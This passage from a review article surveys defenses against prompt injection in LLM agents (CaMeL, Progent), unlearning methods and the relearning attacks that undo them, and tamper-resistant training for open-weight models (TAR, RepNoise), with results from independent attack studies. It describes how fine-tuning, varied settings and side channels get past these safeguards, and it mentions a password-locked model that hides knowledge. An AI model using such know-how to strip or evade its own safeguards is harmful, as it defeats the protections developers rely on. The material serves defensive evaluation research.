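Only one of the seven safeguards, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, blocked most attacks. It cut the success of an evolutionary search from 74% to 3%. A different attack, in which a model rewrites its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the budget. A developer who had run only the first attack would have overestimated the screening model's protection against the second, which succeeded about six times as often.

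### Separating instructions from data

Most of these defenses rely on a model to recognise an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with early efforts to stop SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so the database could not treat the text as a command, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, so newer defenses enforce one outside the model.

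One simple defense is ordinary program code that checks the model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine setups against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Keeping secrets out of a model's output is a narrower task than controlling an agent with many tools.

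#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't use tools. An ordinary program then carries out the plan.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and send that person a report. The privileged model plans three steps: read the notes, extract the address, and send the report. An injection in the notes can't add a fourth step, because the quarantined model that reads the notes can't change the plan. The injection could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

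CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these labels protect the data passed to a tool, which separating the two models alone does not. Before sending the report, the program checks whether the recipient may read it and blocks the call if not.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with no successful injections within its threat model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

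Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their audit, so it has not passed the test that the twelve other defenses failed. In most of their scenarios the attacks were bound to fail against CaMeL because its plan was complete before the agent read any injected text, which is a real advantage over a filter. But CaMeL's developers showed that information can still leak through side channels, which are indirect signs of what the program is doing.

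Fixed plans also limit what an agent can do. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. When they tested CaMeL on tasks that all required this, it completed far fewer of them. An agent that does very little can easily have a low attack success rate, so CaMeL's 77% completion rate matters as much as the absence of successful injections. That 77% comes from tasks that suit CaMeL.

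Another gap appears when several agents work together. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one CaMeL agent reads an injection from a database and treats it as untrusted. The text then reaches an email agent as part of its instructions, so that agent's privileged model reads the injection directly and can send private information to the attacker.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it goes but restricts which tools it may use and how. For example, a rule might allow it to message only a particular colleague. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any they don't allow.

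In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. An injection could cause this model to propose a dangerous permission, so each change is checked by a logic solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules is stricter than another. Progent automatically applies changes that allow nothing new. A person or a preset policy must approve any change that grants a new permission. On AgentDojo, 6% of changes needed approval, and attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

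Progent guarantees that an agent can't gain permissions without approval. This doesn't cover harmful actions that the rules already allow, and it offers little protection if the approver accepts every request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent controls only tool calls, so an injection can still change what the agent tells the user. Li and colleagues found that agents using Progent, too, completed far fewer tasks when they had more tools, because accurate rules for all the tools are hard to write.

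Two independent adaptive tests favour Progent so far. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of five defenses, a low-resource attacker got past all but Progent, though it was not told it was facing Progent. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack specifically for Progent and tried it on a small open model. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, they tried only one hand-written template, on a weak model, and they say an optimised attack might do better.

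These designs have held up better than filters or special training. This is to be expected, because an attacker who has fooled the model must still find a harmful action that the rules permit. But nobody has yet attacked them with nearly as much effort as went into the twelve-defense audit. They also do nothing to stop jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, because they treat the user's request as trustworthy.

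## Unlearning methods and relearning attacks, 2023 to 2026

Jailbreaks work because refusal training changes when a model gives an answer but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. If it succeeds, no prompt can bring the knowledge out, and the developer doesn't have to anticipate every attack.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that researchers use the word both for removing information and for making it harder to get at. Only removal gives the stronger guarantee. They define it for questions that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

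$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. Had the organisation begun in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would have come out the same, apart from the usual randomness of training. Nobody can compute this directly for a large language model, so researchers have to estimate it by trying to get the information back.

### Gradient difference and RMU

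Most unlearning methods start from two collections of text: a forget set, which covers the unwanted material, and a retain set, which stands for everything the model should still be able to do. Gradient difference combines the two in one loss:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

L<sub>forget</sub> and L<sub>retain</sub> are the ordinary training losses, which are high when the model predicts a text badly. Training lowers the total, so the minus sign pushes the model to predict the forget set worse, while α sets the weight of the retain set. Setting α = 0 gives gradient ascent, an older and cruder method. In a made-up run with α = 1, the forget loss rises from 2 to 6 and the retain loss from 2 to 2.5. The total falls from 0 to −3.5, which counts as progress even though the model has become slightly worse at predicting the retain set.

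RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), published in 2024, alters a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It disturbs them in a few layers when the model reads hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on other text.

Neither method directly optimizes for removal as Deeb and Roger define it. A model can make bad predictions about a subject because it has lost the facts or because something prevents it from using them, and the gradient-difference loss is equally low in both cases.

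### Why chance-level accuracy proves little

The usual test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has the same weakness. It is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. After unlearning, a model's accuracy can fall close to that while its general knowledge survives, even if the dangerous knowledge is still in the model.

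Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, examined these scores more closely. The model Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the biology questions correctly. After RMU, or after another method called ELM, it answered about 30% correctly. But only 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four answer letters, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues counted the remaining replies as guesses and scored them at 25%. That gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%, so much of the overall score comes from replies that don't show whether the model knew the answer. The ELM model used the right format 90% of the time and still scored about 30%.

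They then varied the prompt, for instance by rewriting questions as conversations or poems, translating them, or adding irrelevant text in front. Hindi filler text raised the ELM model's score from about 30% to 57.3%. No other method showed a comparable rise, and Jang and colleagues concluded that RMU removes knowledge robustly. They had also used probes, small classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, and found no useful information in the RMU model.

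That conclusion goes too far, because prompts and probes are weak attacks on RMU. RMU was designed to scramble the activations that probes read, so the weights may hold information that no probe can detect. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people jailbroke RMU models by hand after many automated attacks had failed. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* found that jailbreaks previously reported as useless against unlearning can work if applied carefully. It also found that fine-tuning (brief further training) on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had supposedly removed.

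### Recovery from small or harmless data

Researchers call this a relearning attack. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, either because its weights are public or because the company that runs it sells fine-tuning as a service. The attacker doesn't have the original model or the complete forget set, and the attack data contains no answers to the test questions.

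Hu and colleagues ran one experiment on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They picked one book by each author, removed every mention of it from the attack data, and fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of what remained. They then checked whether the model would name the missing book. In another experiment, they had a model unlearn the Harry Potter novels, fine-tuned it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and checked whether it would produce her name. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was shallow, but the names became harder to recover with more unlearning.

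The attack also worked with publicly available material. General information about the main Harry Potter characters, with no text from the novels, was enough to make a model produce memorised passages word for word. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues used general paragraphs based on public articles. In one example, a judge model's relevance score for an answer fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after fine-tuning on two public articles.

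Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, went further and attacked unlearned image classifiers without using the pictures they were meant to forget. After unlearning, accuracy on those pictures was around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100% with a wide variety of unlearning methods.

A control classifier, retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures, also scored about 50% on them, and its score stayed there after the same fine-tuning. The unlearned classifiers therefore could not have learned the missing labels from the retained pictures, and must have kept information that the retrained one never had. However, retraining a large language model from scratch takes far too much compute to be a routine control, and classifiers may retain single pictures differently from how language models retain facts.

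### Teaching the facts again

An obvious objection to relearning attacks is that they may teach the model new information instead of recovering what unlearning failed to remove. A model fine-tuned on a chemistry textbook will answer chemistry questions whether or not it knew any chemistry before. Hu and colleagues note this problem in an earlier study, which used the first three Harry Potter books as attack data and then tested the model on some questions that those books answer.

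The speed at which knowledge returns doesn't show whether a model is remembering it or learning it again, because nobody knows how many training steps separate the two. Deeb and Roger instead test the model on facts missing from the attacker's data. They collect independent facts, so that knowing all but one gives no practical help in guessing the last. After having the model unlearn them all, they split the facts at random into T, which the attacker receives, and V, which the attacker never sees. Fine-tuning on T cannot teach V, so any answers to V that come back must have been in the weights.

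A developer who wants real removal is then looking for the unlearning method U\* that solves

$$U^{*}=\arg\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\mathrm{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

The developer unlearns T and V together, the attacker uses T to modify the resulting model, and a tester measures accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. The attacker picks the attack that makes this accuracy highest, and the developer picks the unlearning method that keeps that maximum low. Mądry and colleagues had framed adversarial training as the same kind of contest. Nobody can run every attack, and Deeb and Roger mostly ran one, which they call retraining on T, so their figures are lower limits on what an attacker could recover.

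They tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of facts from pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. One set paired twentieth-century events with their years, another came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the third was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each set was divided into five splits of 157 facts. Four splits, or 628 facts, formed T, and the fifth formed V. The model unlearned the facts as plain sentences, but the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method that only blocked one phrasing of a fact could not pass.

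To summarise the results they use a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise any model's score a little, and that gain should not count as recovered knowledge.

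Suppose the original model scores 65% on V after retraining on T. The unlearned model scores 29% before the attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 59% after it. The recovery rate is 59/65, or about 91%, but guessing alone would give 25/65, or 38%. Counting only accuracy above chance gives (59 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 85%, so most of the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning.

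For facts from pretraining, Deeb and Roger measured recovery rates of at least 88% for RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. In these tests, unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the model still recovered the years it had been trained to forget.

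Deeb and Roger also tested the attack on a model that they knew still held the hidden facts, much as Zimmermann and colleagues had planted weaknesses in image classifiers. They taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the unlearning could not remove the birthdays from the first. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. The attack could still miss facts in other models. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering T might leave V hidden.

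### Why one set of facts brings back another

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers a hypothesis for why training on T helps recover V even if T contains no information about V. Current methods may add a single inhibitor that suppresses all the forgotten facts in certain contexts. Fine-tuning on a few of those facts would remove the inhibitor, and the others would return together. This hypothesis would also fit the recoveries from harmless data.

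Julian Stastny, commenting on the forum LessWrong, suggested another reading, on which the test is too strict. Even if a magic scalpel could cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, it might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, and a little related training could then restore the missing knowledge. Roger replied that if the knowledge were that easy to rebuild, he would have little confidence that a determined person couldn't do so. For example, if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker who noticed would only need to reverse the answers.

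Roger's argument is stronger, at least for the facts he and Deeb tested. If the missing year of an event can't be guessed from other events, and the model produces it anyway, then the pattern that unlearning left in the weights contained the year. Stastny's worry is more serious for a connected story like Harry Potter, where one part helps in guessing another, which is why the facts need to be independent.

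### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

Random birthdays also served as a fourth dataset for the main test. These facts could not have been in any model's pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger taught them by fine-tuning and then had the model unlearn them. This time the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never been trained on the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model still answered nearly all the questions correctly, a recovery rate in the low thirties is about what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get.

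The first version of the experiment had given the opposite result. The researchers explained on LessWrong that a conference reviewer had noticed duplicate names with different birthdays in the dataset. After they fixed this, the attack no longer recovered the facts. The results for the other three datasets did not change.

Like many other tests of unlearning, TOFU also relies on invented facts that researchers add by fine-tuning. Real uses mostly concern material from pretraining, so a method could do well on TOFU and fail in real use. The evidence that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove comes from a single dataset of random birthdays, and the reason isn't settled. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. One commenter proposed instead that a model memorises each birthday in isolation, so retraining on some cannot help recover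 the rest. But the exact years of historical events also seem largely unrelated to one another, and the attack recovered those about as well as the other facts from pretraining.

### Attack data

Relearning attacks vary a good deal in strength, and the choice of training data matters most. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) attacked several unlearned models by training them on retained data, forgotten data or a mixture of the two. The table gives their results on TOFU for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over forget sets of different sizes. A higher score means the model reproduces more of the forgotten material.

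| Method | Before attack | Retained data | Forgotten data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the material | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| Gradient difference | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.195 |

RMU looks excellent before any attack and good when the attacker has only one kind of data, but with both kinds it has the worst score in the table. Averaging over the three attacks hides this, because it puts RMU (0.339) ahead of gradient ascent (0.350) and gradient difference (0.462). An attacker who has both kinds of data will use both, so the methods should be judged by the last column.

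Forget-Retain Pruning is Chen and colleagues' own method. It zeroes the weights that matter for the forgotten material but matter little for the rest. It resisted the attack best in this comparison, but its general usefulness score before the attack was lower than RMU's, at 0.555 compared with 0.664.

These differences arise partly from how gradients are computed. In a simple layer, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the activation of that weight's input. If the attack data never activate an input, fine-tuning doesn't change the weights attached to it, so any changes that unlearning made there remain. Fine-tuning on retained data may therefore leave edits in place that fine-tuning on forgotten data would undo. Chen and colleagues add that this argument is only approximate.

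McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, saw something similar with K-FADE, a method that estimates which weight changes will suppress the forget set while altering other outputs as little as possible. They attacked K-FADE, RMU and ELM with 200 steps of fine-tuning, in batches of eight examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text returned the models treated with RMU and ELM to their original scores on WMDP's biology questions. K-FADE resisted this attack best, so a tester who used only Wikipedia text could have reported some protection. Fine-tuning on harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set defeated K-FADE too.

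McKinney and colleagues state that none of the methods withstands fine-tuning. For K-FADE, they claim only that a company that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights can apply the same unlearning change again after each customer's training. This lowered accuracy even on models fine-tuned directly on forget-set material. Reapplying the change does not protect a model whose weights are public. They also think the field should measure resistance to limited fine-tuning instead of treating near-random WMDP scores as the goal.

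Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicts resistance to relearning, which could make it possible to estimate resistance without running an attack. Chen and colleagues object that random damage also moves weights a long way. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and the amount relearned was only −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Their own measure, which depends on where the changes fall and not on their overall size, reached −0.78. This measure is useful for screening, but it leaves a lot unexplained, and the 30 models came from only five methods.

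### Learning rate, length and format

An attacker also has to choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Deeb and Roger tried six, the largest 32 times the smallest, and kept the best. In a separate test on a model trained to resist fine-tuning, they needed a wider search to recover the knowledge. Testing only one badly chosen rate could have made that defense look effective.

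Longer attacks are not always stronger. On TOFU, Hu and colleagues' success rate dropped after 40 steps for every unlearned model they tried. Carlini and colleagues recommended checking image attacks by doubling the number of steps, but that check could mislead testers here if they score only the final model. Deeb and Roger instead measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data and took the highest.

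Format affects both how well the attack works and how good the unlearning looks. Retraining on T worked best when the model trained on the full question, the letter and the answer, rather than on the letter alone. Gradient difference looked best when the unlearning, the attack and the test all used multiple-choice questions and the loss covered only the answer, so a developer who tests a method in the format it was trained on gives it the easiest test.

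### Is an adequate attack cheap?

In October 2024 Roger published a LessWrong post about this work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. In the comments he argued that unlearning should suffer less from weak attacks than jailbreak research does. He said that properly attacking a jailbreak defense is slow and frustrating, but that with fine-tuning "even playing the attacker a little gets you massive returns", because defenders find it much harder to patch one attack after another. He considered it hopeless to make a model withstand fine-tuning by an attacker with full access and decent resources.

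Most results since then support him. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues needed 200 steps. Both attacks take far less computation than a typical gradient search for a jailbreak, so researchers who propose an unlearning method have little excuse for not testing it against fine-tuning.

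Tampering attacks are also useful for testing closed models, whose users can only type prompts. The same 2025 paper compared five attacks on a model's inputs with six that tamper with its internals. Success at tampering predicted the success of held-out input attacks and gave a conservative estimate of it. A short fine-tuning run can therefore replace part of a long search for jailbreaks, though it may overstate the danger from users who can only prompt, as RMU's resistance to rephrased questions suggests.

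Deeb and Roger list the compute needed for repeated fine-tuning among their method's drawbacks. Finding suitable facts is harder. They had to filter WMDP because some of its questions relied on the same information, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide neatly into independent facts. Roger suggests targeting the facts a skill depends on, such as the syntax of a programming language, but neither he nor Deeb has tested this.

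A quick attack that recovers nothing still proves little, since the attacker may have used the wrong data or learning rate. Roger trusts the test because he believes nobody can make a model resist fine-tuning. If somebody could, he explained, a developer could train a model to forget a subject unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, even an attacker with the weights would recover nothing, and retraining on T would wrongly indicate that the information was gone.

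## Defenses built to survive fine-tuning, 2024 to 2026

Roger doubted that anybody could make a model withstand fine-tuning by a well-equipped attacker, but several groups were already trying. They wanted tamper resistance, meaning that a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. This matters most for open-weight models, because once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't add a filter, monitor the model's use or recall copies.

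The paper on the best-known of these defenses called extensive stress testing critical and reported more than twenty attacks on the defense. Small changes to those attacks still overturned its result.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It is a form of adversarial training in which the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input:

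1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values, much as RMU does.
2. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. It works out which change to the weights would leave the attacked copy more uncertain about hazardous text.
4. It makes that change to the original model, together with a second change that protects the model's other abilities, and goes back to step 2.

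The whole procedure looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack. L<sub>TR</sub> is low when the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge, L<sub>retain</sub> is low when the model remains good at everything else, and the two λs set the balance. Tracing the effect of every original weight through 64 training steps may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. BPDA takes a similar shortcut when it attacks image defenses.

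The choice of L<sub>TR</sub> was important. An older method rewarded the model for giving the attacker a high training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss spike during the first few steps of the attack, while the loss at later steps stayed low. They rewarded uncertain predictions instead, and by the end of training this hindered the simulated attacker through all 64 steps.

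They then attacked their models, built from Llama 3 8B, with 26 fine-tuning set-ups for biology and 24 each for chemistry and computer security. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The set-ups differed in data, learning rate, batch size and similar choices, and some had broken earlier versions of TAR. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing would score 25%. Post-attack figures are averages over the attacks.

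| Subject | No defense | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

In exchange, the models lost an average of 10.6 percentage points of accuracy on other subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning at some learning rates and against methods that train only a small number of weights. The most common is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

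### Small changes to the attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR and an earlier defense called RepNoise, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers claimed at the time that it resisted 28 adversaries and up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The current version of their paper claims hundreds of steps.

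Qi and colleagues used the models the two teams had released and kept to the teams' threat models, but changed details of the attack or the test.

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR (biology) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, five runs each | At the two higher learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as an undefended model | Best run above 60% in each of three attacks, where the original paper had reported two failures and about 45% |
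| Standard fine-tuning software instead of the developers' own | As vulnerable as an undefended model | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Learning-rate schedule | Not reported | Accuracy largely recovered every time |
| Prompt template | Not reported | First released model rose from about 25% to above 45% with no fine-tuning |
| Harmless or unrelated training data | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | The retain set largely restored accuracy |

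The seed controls the order in which the model sees the training examples. RepNoise's original code never shuffled them, so repeating the attack would always have given the same result. The published figures for both defenses were accurate and fell within the range of the new runs, but a different seed could easily have changed them. An attacker can rerun the attack with different seeds and keep the best result.

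The learning-rate schedule explains more about why TAR had seemed to work. When Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss, it shot up in the first few steps because the gradients were enormous. They suspect the model failed the test because the resulting updates had badly damaged it. People who train large models routinely avoid this problem with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. One of the original attacks had a warm-up of 30 steps, so it reached a third of its full rate by the tenth step. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps, which lowered the rate at the tenth step to a tenth of the full rate, and let the rate decline after the warm-up. With this schedule, the loss fell smoothly.

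This is close to what happened with obfuscated gradients in 2018. The defense disrupted the attacker's search without removing what the attacker was looking for. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a version of this problem during development, when their first loss produced a model that resisted only the first steps of an attack. Changing the loss fixed this against the simulated attacks, but the released model still seems to have relied on making the first steps of fine-tuning difficult.

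The prompt template matters because the standard WMDP test only compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's next token. With the ordinary chat format added, the first released TAR model wrote its answers in sentences, and both GPT-4o and human readers found the right answer in them far more often than chance. The TAR team's second model no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions, a problem the standard benchmarks had not revealed.

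The 28 adversaries were also less varied than they sound. Twenty of them fine-tuned on the same biology text with different settings, much like the near-copies of PGD that Carlini and colleagues had warned about in 2019. Only two used LoRA, which the TAR team's own tests had shown to be effective, and those two counted for little in the mean that the paper's main table reported.

Qi and colleagues accept that both defenses may make attacks harder in some cases, but they suggest that developers make narrower claims. They point to the rating system for safes, in which one grade certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows what protection to expect.

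### The same attack for longer

A defense that survived every change of seed and schedule would still have a problem, because the attacker decides when to stop training. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorted them by the loss the developer minimises. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let the model learn it but try to ruin its general abilities in the process, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

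| Approach | Loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model safe under small changes | max<sub>δ</sub> L<sub>align</sub>(θ + δ) + λL<sub>c</sub>(θ) | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Remove harmful information | L<sub>align</sub>(θ) − βL<sub>h</sub>(θ) + αR<sub>purge</sub>(θ) | RepNoise |
| Rehearse an attack | L<sub>align</sub>(θ) + λR(θ′) | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Tie harmful learning to damage | L<sub>align</sub>(θ) + L<sub>couple</sub>(θ) | SDD, SEAM |

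L<sub>align</sub> is the ordinary loss that keeps a model safe and useful, L<sub>c</sub> is its loss on everyday tasks, and L<sub>h</sub> is its loss on harmful answers. R<sub>purge</sub> penalises useful structure in the activations for harmful text. In the third row, θ′ is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want to find in those weights. L<sub>couple</sub> is low when learning harmful answers would make the model worse at ordinary ones.

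Each loss models a limited attacker. For example, the change δ has a maximum size, and the simulated attack lasts a fixed number of steps. After release, further training moves the weights away from the released version, and nothing renews the protection. A developer could simulate longer attacks but must eventually publish the model, and the attacker decides how much training to do after that.

To test this prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open models. They fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples (3,375 steps), and repeated this at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. They measured harmfulness at 21 points during training with StrongREJECT, a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request.

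All 72 models ended more harmful than at release, with a mean rise of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama 2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and the model's general ability improved during the attack. At the same rate, the six defended Llama 3.1 models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

The comparison with the undefended model is more informative, because a model that starts near zero can hardly become less harmful, and a rise of 0.022 counts towards the 72 as much as a rise of 0.520. In most runs the defense also did little to delay the rise in harmfulness, which came during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model.

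One defense, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr. VAA concentrates safety training on the kinds of example that the model handles worst, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness score at or below 0.069 throughout, at every learning rate. It also made Zephyr much less capable before any attack, with a score of 0.425 on general tests compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. In some other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less capable. With CTRAP, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while its general score fell from 0.574 to 0.501. With VAA, Qwen3's harmfulness ended at 0.241 and its general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which left the attacker with a poor model.

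Each run used a single seed, which is a weakness given what Qi and colleagues found, although 72 results in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. None of the six defenses belongs to RepNoise's group. The attack was also limited to three passes through one dataset, so a longer one might defeat VAA on Zephyr.

### Searching for the strongest setting

An attacker who can vary the settings as well as the length of training will look for the best combination. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, automated that search. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models, five of which were defended versions of Llama 3 8B, including one with TAR. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data in different ways, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one alters its internal representations while it answers. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations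 of settings, and the result is the best of them:

$$\max_{h}\;\mathrm{SR}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(h)\ge 0.9\,C_0$$

Here h is a combination of settings, SR is the StrongREJECT score after the attack, C is accuracy on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and C<sub>0</sub> is that accuracy before the attack. A model that starts at 45% must therefore score at least 40.5% after the attack.

The cap on lost capability excludes attacks that make a model compliant but badly damage its abilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap and simply maximised harmfulness, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The model agreed to harmful requests but would probably have been little help with them. The attack on CTRAP and Zephyr would narrowly exceed the cap, because it lowered the model's general score by about 13%, though on different tests.

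Even with the cap, all 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model, the clearest gain of any defense. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of that drop came from not following the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then tuned two of the defenses against a weaker LoRA attack, which ran for at most 64 steps on data containing only 2% harmful examples. Booster's score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version they tried, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82. A paper that reported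 only the weaker attack could have presented Booster as a near-complete success on Qwen3-8B.

*TamperBench* cites a review of the field that found a similar gap between developers and outsiders. Developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas independent testers find that the best defenses withstand several hundred. *TamperBench* tests whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they lack the relevant knowledge, and most of its models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were no harder to tamper with.

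Some attackers may not need to fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two well-known attacks that need little compute on models defended with TAR and SEAM. Success rates that had mostly been below 10% rose to between 16% and 96%, though TAR generally held up better than SEAM. TAR's threat model covered only fine-tuning, so it excluded these attacks, but anyone who downloads the weights can use them.

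### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

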